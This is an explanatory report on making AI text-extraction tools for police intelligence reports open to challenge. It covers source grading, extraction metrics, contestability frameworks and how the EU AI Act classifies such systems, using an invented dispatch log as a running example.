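# Contestable AI in Criminal Intelligence Analysis: Extracting Data from Police Reports under Human Review and Audit

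## What criminal intelligence analysis is and why its software should be open to challenge

In criminal intelligence analysis, trained staff gather what a police force knows about crimes, people and places, judge how far to trust it, and draw inferences that investigators and commanders can act on. Much of the raw material is free text, such as emergency call logs, officers' notes and tip-offs. In *Improving Policing with Natural Language Processing*, Dixon and Birks (2021) pointed out that police agencies collect such text for investigation or administration but typically lack the skills or resources to analyse it at scale. They proposed using natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, but warned that people who use its models without adequate knowledge may perpetuate bias already in the text.

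This kind of software turns a paragraph into a structured record of who was where, when, and with what. Some of those records will be wrong, and an error may point an investigation at somebody who never learns that the record exists. This is why there is interest in making such software contestable, meaning that the system and the procedure around it let people question an output and have it corrected or reversed. Maoro and Geierhos (2025), in *Contestable AI for criminal intelligence analysis*, described a German prototype designed to be contestable, an aim they found missing from earlier work on extracting data from police reports.

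### What an analyst does

The *Criminal Intelligence Manual for Analysts* (2011), a training manual from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), defines information as raw knowledge, which becomes intelligence once somebody has evaluated its source and content. *Intelligence cycle* (2026), guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, divides the work into a cycle of direction, collection, collation, evaluation, analysis and dissemination. Managers first decide which gaps in their knowledge matter. Staff then collect reports, store them so that colleagues can find them again, and assess their reliability. The analyst works out what the material means, and the result goes to whoever has a decision to make.

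Analysts often draw link charts, which are diagrams of who has dealings with whom. UNODC teaches a paper version of the method, and software would take over its early steps. The analyst gathers the files, field reports and informant reports, reads them, and underlines the people, organisations, number plates and addresses that matter. The analyst then enters these in a grid, called an association matrix, where each cell shows whether two of them are connected and whether the connection is confirmed or only suspected. Finally, the analyst counts the links for each entry, draws the chart with solid lines for confirmed links and dotted lines for suspected ones, and redraws it until it is easy to read.

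UNODC regards the chart as a tool and an inference as the first truly analytical product. An inference may be a hypothesis (a tentative explanation that needs more information), a prediction, an estimation about a whole from a sample, or a well-supported conclusion. Detectives call a hypothesis a lead when it names a person and suggests where to look next. Other work ends in a longer document, such as a profile of one suspect and his associates, or an assessment that helps managers decide where to send officers.

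The College of Policing's *Professional guidance to analysis* (2025) recommends the analysis of competing hypotheses, one of the methods analysts have for catching their own mistakes. The analyst lists the rival explanations along the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then judges for each cell how likely that evidence would be if that explanation were true. The analyst removes evidence that fits every explanation, because it does not help to choose between them. The method guards well against favouring one explanation, but it can be applied only to the evidence in the table. If software has dropped a sentence from a report or turned a doubt into a fact, careful reasoning afterwards will not correct the error.

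None of this proves a case. UNODC defines intelligence as knowledge designed for action and evidence as data from which to establish proof, and says that gathering intelligence usually comes before gathering evidence. On the probability scale that British analysts share, a "realistic possibility" means about 40% to just under 50%. An assessment that is more likely wrong than right can therefore be a sound reason to ask more questions, but a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

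Evidence and intelligence also have different safeguards. The defence can challenge evidence at trial, but intelligence may never be tested this way because national law may protect it from disclosure in criminal proceedings. A mistaken link can then lead to surveillance or a stop before anyone outside the force has had a chance to object. *Intelligence Analysis Standards* (2026), from the International Association of Law Enforcement Intelligence Analysts (IALEIA), requires analysts to include any exculpatory data in their products alongside incriminating data. An analyst who works from extracted records can do that only if the extraction kept the exculpatory data.

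### The reports themselves

"Police report" covers several kinds of writing, and they have little in common beyond the letterhead.

| Kind of report | Who writes it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch log | Call handlers and dispatchers, often during the call, with later additions from officers at the scene | To send help and keep a timed record |
| Officer narrative | The officer who attended or investigated | To set out the incident and the steps taken, for supervisors, detectives and prosecutors |
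| Field interview card | An officer who stops or talks to someone in the street | To note who was where and with whom, often with no crime in view |
| Graded intelligence report | The officer or staff member who receives the information | To submit and evaluate information, control its spread, protect its source and leave an audit trail |
| Press release | The police press office | To make police work visible and supply the news media |

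Maoro and Geierhos trained their prototype on press releases, whose authors write for strangers and mostly describe closed incidents. An intelligence report should also make sense to an outsider. The College of Policing's *Completing an intelligence report* (2026) asks for text that is clear, free of abbreviations and understandable without other documents. Dispatch logs follow no such rule. Here is an invented one:

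> Sun 2310. Caller reports two males outside the Crown on Mill St, one in a black jacket. Caller thinks the taller male had a knife. No knife found. Male 1 (black jacket) states he arrived at 2330.

A police officer would read this in ten seconds. For software it holds at least five traps.

- The knife is a suspicion, and it belongs to the caller. A record that reads "taller male: knife" has promoted a belief to a fact.
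- "No knife found" mentions a knife in order to report its absence. Even then, the sentence tells us only that a search failed to turn one up.
- "The Crown" is presumably a pub, but many British pubs share the name, and in British legal writing the same two words can mean the prosecution.
- "Sun" is a day without a date. Only the date on which someone created the log can show which Sunday it was.
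- The caller's man in a black jacket and "Male 1 (black jacket)" may or may not be the same man. If Male 1 is telling the truth, he arrived twenty minutes after the call and the caller saw somebody else. The log also leaves open whether the taller man was the one in the jacket.

### Grading the source

Police have long used source grading to keep a record of doubt with the information itself. They mark a piece of intelligence with codes that show how reliable the source and the information are. British forces use the 3x5x2 form, named for the number of options in its three fields.

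The first field rates the source. A reliable source (1) is competent and has a record of giving sound information. An untested source (2) has given the receiving officer no information before, or none that anyone has substantiated. A source is not reliable (3) if staff have reasonable grounds to doubt them, perhaps because of their motives. The College of Policing also tells staff to enter "not reliable" whenever a source fails either test for code 1. Read literally, this instruction would cover every first-time caller, although "untested" clearly fits them better.

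The second field records how the source came to know the information. Grade A means first-hand knowledge, B means second-hand knowledge corroborated by separate intelligence, and C means uncorroborated second-hand knowledge. D means staff cannot assess the information, and E means they suspect it is false. The third field governs sharing. P permits it for a policing purpose, and C permits it on stated conditions. Under one such condition, the recipient may use the intelligence only covertly and may not rely on it in isolation as evidence or to support an arrest.

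Suppose an officer turned the Mill Street call into an intelligence report. The caller is untested and saw the men in person, so the caller's account is graded 2A. Male 1 is also untested and knows at first hand when he arrived, so his statement is 2A too. If the two accounts conflict, the grades don't help in choosing between them. The form also has no code for hesitation, so a caller who thinks there was a knife gets the same A as one who is sure. "No knife found" might carry no grade at all, because the College of Policing usually considers information from officers reliable.

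Grades also affect how links are drawn on a chart. UNODC teaches a similar scheme, the 4x4, in which a letter rates the source and a number rates the information. Only the four best combinations (A1, A2, B1 and B2) count as confirmed and are drawn as solid lines. A caller of unknown reliability is rated X, so any line from the taller man to a knife would be dotted. If extraction software keeps the link but loses the grade, whoever draws the chart can't tell whether the line should be solid or dotted.

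### Extraction and its scores

The basic operations resemble the underlining and grid-filling of the paper method. A *span* is a stretch of text that a person or program has marked as one piece of information, such as "black jacket". *Named-entity recognition* (NER) finds spans and assigns each a type, such as person, place or organisation; despite the term, a span need not be a proper name. *Relationship extraction* identifies whether and how two spans are connected. In the sentence "The driver left the van on Station Road", NER should find the driver, the van and the road, and relationship extraction should link the van to the road as its location.

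To score a system, researchers have people mark up a sample of reports by hand and compare the software's output with theirs. A true positive (TP) is an item that both marked. A false positive (FP) is one that only the software marked, and a false negative (FN) is one that it missed. Three measures follow:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

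Precision is the share of outputs that are correct, and recall is the share of true items that the system found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average. If a batch of reports contains ten true spans and the software marks eight, six of them correctly, precision is 6/8, or 0.75, recall is 6/10, or 0.60, and F1 is about 0.67.

In a second batch with eight true spans, another system marks ten spans and again gets six right. Its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.75, and its F1 is the same 0.67, but the first system missed four true items while the second produced four false ones. A detective looking for a missing child might well prefer the second system, but a man who appears on a chart by mistake would not. The formulas also give every item equal weight, so a wrongly extracted knife counts no more than a wrongly extracted street name.

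### What contestability adds

Unless a system scores perfectly, someone must still find and correct its errors. In October 2024, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) convened experts in Vienna who expected AI to help extract and label text but held that people must still validate the results. They also warned that relying on flawed output from opaque systems can lead to wrongful arrest. OSCE's *Harnessing New Technologies to Enhance Crime Analysis* (2025) summarises their opinions and offers no measurements.

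Contestability gets confused with several related ideas. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude et al., 2025), an interview study with 14 experts in the regulation and design of AI, starts from the problem that technical, legal and design researchers use the same words for different things. The Mill Street log helps to distinguish contestability from these related ideas.

*Explanation* gives people information about how a system works or why it produced an output. For example, a screen that highlights "had a knife" as the basis for a weapon entry explains the entry but does not change it.

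*Human oversight* means that a person monitors the system and can intervene. A sergeant who approves each new record provides this oversight, but Male 1 has no part in the process.

*Auditability* means that an examiner can reconstruct what happened. An inspector may be able to find out a year later which software version made the weapon entry and who accepted it, but the entry could still be wrong.

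Machine learning researchers use *recourse* to mean a person's ability to get a different result by changing something about themselves or their conduct. Suppose the system flags Male 1 for being seen at the Crown, but the man seen there was someone else. If the flag lapses once Male 1 drinks elsewhere, he still has recourse.

With *contestability*, Male 1 or his lawyer can point to the words "No knife found", and someone with the authority to correct the record must consider the objection and make the correction if the objection is sound. People usually need an explanation first, because they can hardly dispute what they do not understand. Schmude and colleagues describe explanation as supplying the information that a challenge needs.

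Maoro and Geierhos divide the parties involved into four groups, using a framework by the design researcher Kars Alfrink and colleagues. *System developers* build, train and maintain the software. *Human controllers* are the investigators and analysts who use it and can override it. *Decision subjects* are the people a resulting decision affects, in this case Male 1, his companion and possibly the caller. *Third parties* are outside bodies that scrutinise the system, such as regulators, courts, auditors and civil society groups. Theories of contestability differ on what each group should be able to challenge.

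Existing professional rules help controllers and auditors more than decision subjects. IALEIA accepts language processing as a legitimate tool provided that a person stays in the loop, agencies document the model's limitations, and the work is reproducible and auditable, with a recorded origin for its data. Before sharing intelligence, staff must remove anything that could identify the source, and UNODC wants the result to hide even whether the source was a person or a device. This protects informants from reprisal, but it also removes some of the detail that a wrongly suspected person would need to show that the report is about someone else.

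## Deciding who must be able to challenge what

Before building a contestable system, its designers must decide who may dispute its outputs, which outputs they may dispute, and what must happen when an objection is sound. Researchers have developed general requirements from cases such as credit scoring and medical diagnosis. Maoro and Geierhos started with the framework of Alfrink and colleagues (2023), added requirements from other authors, and asked whether a tool for reading police reports needs each one. They cut several on the premise that software that only labels text makes no decision about a person.

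### The general requirements

Alfrink and colleagues list five features a system should have. If software had read the Mill Street log and recorded "taller male: knife", those features would work roughly as follows.

- *Built-in safeguards* limit what the system can do alone. The weapon entry might have to pass a second program or a human reviewer before it reaches the database.
- *Interactive control* lets people correct or override an output. An analyst could delete the entry.
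- *Explanations of system behaviour* give people what they need to check an output. The analyst could see the words behind the entry and the software's confidence in it.
- *Human review and intervention requests* let people ask for somebody to look again. The taller man, or a lawyer acting for him, could put an objection on record.
- *Tools for scrutiny* give outsiders information about the system as a whole, such as its training data and error rates.

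Developers build the safeguards. Decision subjects are among the intended users of everything else on the list.

The framework also has six practices for the people who develop and run the system. With *ex-ante safeguards*, developers try to foresee harm and decide in advance who can contest what and who is responsible. *Agonistic development* brings people with opposed interests into the design while choices such as the labelling scheme are still open. *Quality assurance during development* measures accuracy and bias, while *quality assurance after deployment* monitors both the software's outputs and people's corrections to them, since people can introduce bias too. *Risk mitigation* includes teaching users about the system's weaknesses, and *third-party oversight* continues throughout.

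The case for starting so early draws heavily on Almada's *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), a paper on the right to human intervention in data protection law. In Maoro and Geierhos's summary, Almada argues that challenging a decision after it is made does not always protect people well, so designers should also allow for intervention beforehand. At a minimum, in a passage quoted in *Designing for Contestation* (2021), Almada requires that users and third parties can effectively seek human intervention in a given automated decision. Almada also doubts that people think hard when they only have to confirm or correct a machine's answer, and proposes that the system make them choose between several options. For the Mill Street log, a screen could offer three: the caller's man in a black jacket and Male 1 are the same man, they are different men, or the evidence is not enough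 to tell.

A challenger also needs information. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, asked what a patient must know to dispute a diagnosis, and regarded a bare right to disagree as empty. They list thirteen items of four kinds:

- *Data*: the types of personal data used and their sources.
- *Bias*: the training data, who labelled it, and what tests for bias the system has undergone.
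- *Performance*: the system's accuracy, the tests that measured it, the key inputs to this diagnosis, the alternatives with their probabilities, and the conditions under which doctors would reconsider.
- *Division of labour*: what the AI did, what the professionals did, and who is responsible.

Under Ploug and Holm's proposal, hospitals and developers must have all thirteen items of information ready for anyone who objects, but the only duty that always applies is to tell the patient that AI advice played a part. They add that the list may be necessary but insufficient where interests conflict, as in legal matters. Policing is a hard case of this kind. A doctor and a patient both want the right diagnosis, but a suspect may want the police to know as little as possible, and the police may have good reason to hide that a file exists. The duty to tell every person that AI was involved is therefore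 the hardest to carry over to policing.

Henin and Le Métayer (2021) added a procedure for the argument, which they tried out on credit decisions. They treat a preliminary decision as a *statement*. Someone challenges it by appealing to a norm, rule or principle, the other side defends or revises it with evidence, and the exchange repeats until they agree. If the statement were "taller male: knife", the taller man's lawyer might cite a rule that a record must not present a belief as a fact. The police could point to the words "had a knife", and the lawyer could point to "Caller thinks" and "No knife found". They might then settle on "caller suspected a knife; none found".

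In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) consider the idea sound but its formal version hard to use, because someone would have to write out all the decision norms in logic and rank the arguments by strength. That objection is probably weaker for text extraction than for lending, because most disputes about an extracted record involve a single norm, that the record should match the report.

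### How Maoro and Geierhos adapted them

Maoro and Geierhos argue that built-in safeguards only partly apply, because the system takes no action by itself and passes all its outputs to a person. They kept one element, a stored record of the software's predictions and users' changes.

They kept interactive control in full. A user must be able to correct any output, partly because mistakes spread from one step to the next. The software predicts links between spans it has already marked, so when an analyst corrects a span, the old links become unreliable. The software then has to predict the links again, and the analyst has to check the new ones.

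They dropped *local explanations*, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a particular output. They argue that choosing a suitable method is difficult and that explaining thousands of predictions per report takes a lot of computation. The explanations might help a user understand a crime-type label, but they would reveal less about spans and links, and there would be too many for people to take in. They offer visual displays, confidence scores and the log instead.

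Explaining every prediction would be impractical. A report with 50 spans has 1,225 possible pairs, and even after the software rules out impossible combinations, no analyst would read an explanation for each. Extracted labels are also easier to check than credit scores, because the evidence for them is in the report. Anyone who can read the Mill Street log can judge whether "taller male: knife" is a fair record of it. But the confidence scores are a weaker substitute for explanations than they sound. Maoro and Geierhos describe an interface that shows scores for predicted crime types, but they mention none for spans or links, which is where uncertainty about the knife would appear.

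"Contestable AI in Criminal Intelligence Analysis" also lets users correct anything without giving evidence, whereas Henin and Le Métayer's procedure would require a justification for each challenge. The reason is that having to justify thousands of small corrections would make the system slow and tiresome. That is surely right for a mislabelled street, but the rule treats all corrections alike. If an analyst removes the link between a man and a knife, the log will show the removal but not the reason, so a later reader cannot tell a careful correction from a slip. A system could ask for a one-line reason only when a change makes or breaks a link between a person and a weapon.

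Maoro and Geierhos accept the need for tools for scrutiny and meet it mainly by publishing an account of their data, labelling, tests and results. They suggest that outsiders could also query the logs to see how often users correct each kind of output. But their dataset is proprietary, so an outside body cannot easily rerun the evaluation.

The prototype follows the development practices less fully, since it was never meant for real investigations and involved no stakeholders besides its authors. They therefore set aside ex-ante safeguards and third-party oversight, though they call both important for future work. Logging provides a basis for quality assurance after deployment, and they count training for annotators and users as risk mitigation. They claim to have kept agonistic development, but they interpret it as giving users many ways to explore and edit the data, which is much less than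 letting people with opposed interests argue over the design.

The Mill Street log shows the difference. The prototype's scheme has labels for people, objects and places, and a link for an object that belongs to a person, but no label for suspicion or denial. An analyst who finds the taller man linked to a knife can either keep the link, which records the caller's belief as fact, or delete it, which erases the belief. A right to correct every output is of little use when the scheme cannot express the correct answer. A defence lawyer involved in the design would probably have raised this problem early.

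### Whether labelling text decides anything about a person

Maoro and Geierhos call the requirements for decision subjects "rather low". The press releases they use name nobody and describe events rather than people under investigation. The software decides only whether a passage is relevant and what type of information it holds. An investigator must then assess the result and transfer it to the case by hand. If the police later accuse someone, that person would dispute the allegation with the investigator, who takes responsibility for it. Maoro and Geierhos concede that extracted information could lead to a decision about somebody's rights and freedom, but they do not count that as the system's decision.

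This argument is partly right, since a suspect has little reason to care whether software has labelled "Sunday" as a time, and a complaint about a stop should go to whoever ordered it. But the argument is weaker outside the prototype, because it relies partly on the absence of names, which is peculiar to press releases. Intelligence reports are often written to record who did what, and once a report contains a name, a link between a person and a knife is a claim about a specific individual.

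Manual assessment also covers less than it seems to, because investigators can assess only what the software shows them. Maoro and Geierhos propose using the extracted data to filter large collections by crime type, place or period. If the software fails to mark a report as relevant, the report never appears in the search and nobody assesses it, even if it could clear a suspect. They also observe that counting the amount of a drug someone is carrying "would allow an automated decision" about whether that person has exceeded a possession limit. Such a decision would concern a person and would be based directly on the labels.

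Nor does a dispute with the investigator necessarily reach the software's error. Suppose officers stop the taller man because a chart shows him with a knife. He complains, and a sergeant apologises. If the matter ends there, the link stays in the database for the next analyst to find. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists five ways in which a challenge can fail, and this is the last of them:

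1. The person never learns why the decision went against them.
2. They receive an explanation but no evidence with which to check it.
3. They have evidence but nowhere to take it.
4. A forum exists, but it has no clear standards for success.
5. The challenge succeeds and nobody corrects the record.

The taller man may not get even that far, because he may never connect the stop with a piece of software. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of how such disputes unfold, lists two factors, among others, that shape their outcome: how tangible the harm is and whether people can attribute it. Its cases often ended in partial or reversible success.

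The low rating is therefore defensible for the demonstration Maoro and Geierhos built on anonymous press releases. They leave to future research how such a system affects decision subjects and how to make it contestable for them. A police force that loaded reports naming people into the same software could not assume that the rating still applied.

### Grounds for reversing a decision

Even a suspect who knows about the software needs grounds for a challenge. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, count a decision as contestable when the person it affects receives information strong enough to support a demand for its revocation, which they take to include review, correction and a rerun of the procedure. Information meets their *triggering standard* if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, and their *overturn standard*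 if it is enough to reverse the decision. Their definition requires only the triggering standard.

For simplicity, Huang and Grote assume that a machine makes the whole decision. They set aside cases where a person decides with a model's help, because the decision subject then has to understand both what the model produced and what the person made of it, which makes the decision more complicated to contest. Police analysis is one of the cases they set aside, but their reason for doing so counts against Maoro and Geierhos.

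Huang and Grote then examine *counterfactual explanations*, which describe how an output would change if the input were different, for example that a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. They can expose discrimination, for instance if changing only a job applicant's race would have secured an interview, but they are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. If the police told the taller man that the system would not have flagged him without the knife, he would learn that the knife mattered, but not that the log contains the words "No knife found".

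Freiesleben and colleagues make the more formal argument. They consider yes-or-no decisions about an individual and compare three versions of each:

Actual decision: 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0

Epistemically correct decision: 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0

Normatively correct decision: y

Here y is the fact the decision-maker wants to know, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. The person's true features are x, and x̃ is what the decision-maker has on file. The true probability is p, the model's estimate is p̂, and τ is the threshold that reflects how much risk of error the decision-maker accepts. A person can contest a decision on epistemic grounds if it differs from what x and p warrant, and on normative grounds if it differs from y.

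Standard explanation methods probe how p̂ behaves for inputs close to x̃. Suppose an explanation indicates that asking for a larger loan would raise an applicant's chance of approval. This odd result suggests that the model is wrong somewhere near her case, but it does not show that the model is wrong about her, so it does not give the bank sufficient reason to change its decision. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that do give a decision-maker sufficient reason by its own standards, and each has a counterpart in extraction.

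*Incorrect feature values* are wrong information about the individual that would change the decision if corrected. An example is a record that states as fact that the taller man had a knife. *Neglected overruling evidence* is further information that would overturn the decision if considered, such as camera footage showing that the taller man's hands were empty. *Predictive multiplicity* occurs when equally well-supported models disagree about the same person. A force could check for it by running a second model on the sentence in question. Maoro and Geierhos compared several language models before choosing one to mark spans, so the check is feasible.

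The scheme fits imperfectly, because an investigator deciding whether to stop somebody applies no numerical threshold. Still, it shows that extraction's role in a decision is to produce x̃, the information on file. A wrong label may therefore be the incorrect feature value that entitles someone to a reversal, so "the system only labels text" is a poor reason for keeping decision subjects away from it. The argument does, however, support Maoro and Geierhos on local explanations. If these explanations cannot establish that a particular decision was wrong, the prototype lost little by omitting them, provided that a challenger can see the source text.

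Stewart also distinguishes explanation from evidence and tries to measure how much access to evidence matters. The study covers 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, some of them in criminal justice. Among the 120 that had concluded, challengers with at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and those with none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart expects that selection explains much of the gap and calls the result diagnostic rather than causal. Another weakness is that one researcher did all the coding and, in borderline cases, credited challengers with partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. People who can do that probably have better cases anyway. The study is more convincing on the smaller point that evidence alone is not enough. In six cases against online platforms, challengers had full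 access but lost because the law gave the platforms immunity.

### What the definitions demand, and how to test for it

Under Huang and Grote's narrow definition of contestability, an extraction system must let a person affected by a police action trace the action to the record behind it, see the sentence the software took that record from, and learn of any doubt about the software's interpretation. Controls for investigators alone would not satisfy the definition, because it requires the information to reach the affected person.

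Moreira and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, define contestability broadly, as mechanisms that let stakeholders dispute, review and revise automated outcomes. Alfrink and colleagues extend it to the whole life of a system. A police force that accepted this wider view would also have to open the labelling scheme, training data and testing to challenge. Huang and Grote would treat most of this as a matter of *justification*, meaning whether using a model is defensible for the population as a whole. They place the burden of justification on developers and authorities, because ordinary people lack the expertise to evaluate a model.

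Maoro and Geierhos borrowed the broad list but left out most of the decision subject's role, which the narrow definition protects. A police force needs both decision subjects and auditors to be able to challenge the system. The taller man cannot be expected to discover that a model misreads denials across thousands of reports, and an auditor can know the model's average error rate without knowing whether the taller man had a knife.

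*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a test for any such system. People affected by a decision must be able to find out how to dispute it. Someone impartial must promptly reconsider the decision, and the explanation and remedy must make sense by the authority's published standards. During a covert inquiry, the decision subject cannot exercise these rights in person, so a third party would have to act as a trusted intermediary, a role that Maoro and Geierhos also mention. The table lists these requirements as checks that someone could run on a working system.

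| Requirement | Who holds the right | Observable test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct any extracted span, link or crime type | Human controller | Delete the link between the taller male and the knife. It disappears from the current chart, and the earlier version remains in the log. |
| See the source text behind a record | Human controller; decision subject or representative once police act on the record | Pick twenty records at random. Each one opens the sentence it came from. |
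| Record suspicion and denial | Human controller; decision subject, by request | Enter the Mill Street log. The corrected record can hold both "caller suspects a knife" and "none found". |
| Give reasons for serious changes | Human controllers and third parties who read the record later | Remove a link between a person and a weapon. The software asks for a reason and stores it. |
| Know that software contributed to an action | Decision subject, or a third party while secrecy lasts | Choose a past stop. The file shows whether an extracted link helped to prompt it. |
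| Obtain an impartial second look | Decision subject or representative | Submit a trial objection. Someone who did not approve the record answers by a stated date and has the power to change it. |
| Have a correction take effect everywhere | Decision subject; third party | Correct a record, then search charts and exported copies for the old version. |
| Examine data, labels and error rates | Third party | An outside examiner reruns the evaluation and obtains the published scores. |
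| Dispute the design before use | All groups, through representatives where necessary | The design file lists objections to the labelling scheme and the developers' answer to each. |

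## Establishing which legal duties apply

Some of the checks that a contestable system should pass are also legal obligations. A police force's obligations depend on where it operates and what its software is for. Two laws matter most in the European Union. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), usually called the AI Act, treats AI systems much as product law treats machinery, and places its heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 governs how police handle personal data, whether or not they use AI. Germany's constitution sets further limits. The United Kingdom has no counterpart to the AI Act, and in 2025 it loosened its own version of the directive's rules.

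### The law-enforcement uses in Annex III

A stand-alone AI system is high-risk only if its intended purpose appears in *Annex III* of the AI Act, a closed list covering eight areas. Under law enforcement it names five uses:

- (a) assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime;
- (b) polygraphs and similar tools;
- (c) evaluating the reliability of evidence during an investigation or prosecution;
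- (d) assessing a person's risk of offending or reoffending, so long as the assessment does not rest solely on profiling, or assessing personality traits or past criminal behaviour;
- (e) profiling people in the course of detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime.

A further entry, under public services, covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls or set priorities for dispatch. A tool that read the Mill Street log during the call and decided how quickly to send a car would be high-risk under this entry. It is less clear whether the entry covers a tool that assigned crime types to archived logs. The wording sets no time limit, but it lists classification alongside dispatch, which suggests that legislators had live calls in mind.

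Text extraction is not on the list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, are the best guide to how regulators will treat it, though they are not law. Consultation on them ran until 23 July, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy.

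The draft interprets point (c) as covering checks on whether evidence is authentic, intact, from a reliable source and consistent with other information. It excludes tools that only work with information already collected, such as those for data extraction and linking, document clustering, timeline reconstruction, translation and search. On this reading, a program that extracts "black jacket" from a log does not evaluate evidence.

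The tool would probably become high-risk under point (c) if it also graded sources automatically or checked statements for consistency. The European Commission gives software that assesses the credibility of informants or witnesses as an example of a high-risk system, so a tool that proposed "2A" for the Mill Street caller would probably qualify. A program that warned an analyst that the caller's sighting conflicts with Male 1's stated arrival time would be testing one statement against another. Both features would help the analyst, and the consistency check might clear Male 1. However, point (c) applies only during an open investigation or prosecution, so it might not cover the same features when they run on intelligence that nobody has yet attached to a case.

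Maoro and Geierhos rely heavily on the investigator who assesses every output, but under the Commission's draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose falls under Annex III. It can matter only at the next step, as evidence that the software's task is minor.

### The exemption and its limit

Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets a provider, meaning whoever develops a system or has it developed and puts it into service under their own name, exempt a system that Annex III would otherwise catch. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

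- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a completed human activity;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The first condition seems to fit extraction closely. Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives as an example "an AI system that transforms unstructured data into structured data". The fourth condition seems to fit almost as well, because the same recital lists indexing, searching and linking as preparatory tasks.

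The European Commission wants providers to interpret both conditions narrowly. Sorting visa documents into fixed folders is a narrow procedural task, provided the software does not rank documents, hide any of them or label them "useful" or "less useful". A task is no longer preparatory if the software evaluates the individual case or recommends an outcome. The prototype of Maoro and Geierhos first decides whether a passage is relevant, which comes close to labelling it "useful" or "less useful". If analysts see only the passages it judges relevant, it also hides the rest of the report. A version that marked every passage and left the whole report on screen would have a better claim to the exemption.

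A provider also cannot obtain the exemption by splitting a system into smaller parts. If an extraction module feeds a risk-scoring module and their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, the draft guidelines treat the two as one high-risk system. An extraction module stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to such outputs.

The exemption never applies to a system on the Annex III list that profiles people. Such a system is always high-risk, however narrow its task. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their reliability, behaviour, location or movements. Under the guidelines, an evaluation must involve some prediction, assessment or judgement, so sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling.

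### Two systems, classified

A tool that labels people, places, objects and crime types in anonymous press releases does not assess whether the releases are true, and it cannot profile anyone if they contain no personal data. It therefore falls outside the list, and its provider does not need the exemption or the paperwork that comes with it.

The first objection is that an anonymous press release can still identify someone. If it describes a 34-year-old man arrested in a small village on a given Sunday, his neighbours can work out who he is, and a force that holds the arrest record certainly can. But labelling the release still does not amount to evaluating the man. The second, more serious objection is that classification depends on what the provider intends the system to be used for, so training a model on press releases does not keep it out of the high-risk category once somebody offers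 it for use on case files. The first tool is outside that category as long as it is intended for use on press releases.

The second system reads internal reports, finds named people, and links them to each other and to places, vehicles and weapons. Its provider can reasonably argue for light regulation. The draft guidelines list extraction, linking and even searches over networks of linked records among the tasks outside "point 6", the whole law-enforcement entry. The AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement*, the Commission's page of worked examples, places a crime-linkage system outside the profiling entry, although the system analyses police reports, suspect descriptions, clothing and socio-demographic indicators. The provider can also make a privacy argument, since Europol's *AI and policing* (2024) observes that software can extract names and phone numbers from text messages without an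 officer having to read them, which reduces the personal data that police process.

However, the passage about extraction and linking explains what counts as evaluating evidence under point (c), so it is a weak basis for a conclusion about profiling under point (e). The crime-linkage example connects incidents, and its forecasts don't concern any particular individual. The AI Act Service Desk gives another example that is a closer match, a high-risk system that helps identify potential suspects from witness descriptions and other personal data. If an analyst asks the second system for every man in a black jacket whom earlier reports connect with the Crown and with knives, it returns a list of potential suspects.

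The disagreement is about whether gathering statements about a person amounts to evaluating that person. Displaying the twelve sentences that contain a man's name, in date order, is close to ordinary filing. Inferring an association between two men because their names keep appearing together is a judgement about both, and so is ranking men by how well they fit the caller's description. Most link analysis products offer inference or ranking of this kind, because it is what makes them useful.

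A force should therefore treat the second system as high-risk unless its functions stop at retrieval. A provider who complies unnecessarily wastes money, but one who wrongly claims the exemption leaves the men on the list without the Act's protections. That provider also faces reclassification of the system by the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and a fine if the provider was trying to avoid the rules.

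### What high-risk status brings, and when

The Act divides duties between the provider and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. A police force that builds its own tool is both provider and deployer.

| Duty | Main articles | Effect on an extraction system |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | 12, 19, 26 | The system records events automatically. Provider and deployer keep the logs under their control for at least six months. |
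| Human oversight | 14, 26 | The provider designs the system so that trained staff can understand its limits, guard against over-reliance and override an output. The deployer assigns competent people to do so. |
| Documentation | 11, 13 | The provider prepares a technical file and gives users instructions that state the system's accuracy and known risks. |
| Impact assessment | 27 | A public body assesses the effect on fundamental rights before first use. |
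| Registration | 49 | Police systems go into a section of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. |
| Explanation | 86 | A person whom a decision significantly and adversely affects can ask the deployer what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. |

The last duty comes closest to contestability. It would let the taller man ask what part the software played in the decision to stop him, if the stop affected him seriously enough. However, other EU or national law may restrict this right, and police secrecy is a likely ground for doing so. The Act also does not specify what makes an answer good. Schmude and colleagues note that European rules on explanation generally leave open whether it should cover the system as a whole or the single decision. Article 86 at least ties the explanation to a decision, but an answer could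 arguably satisfy the article without quoting the source text.

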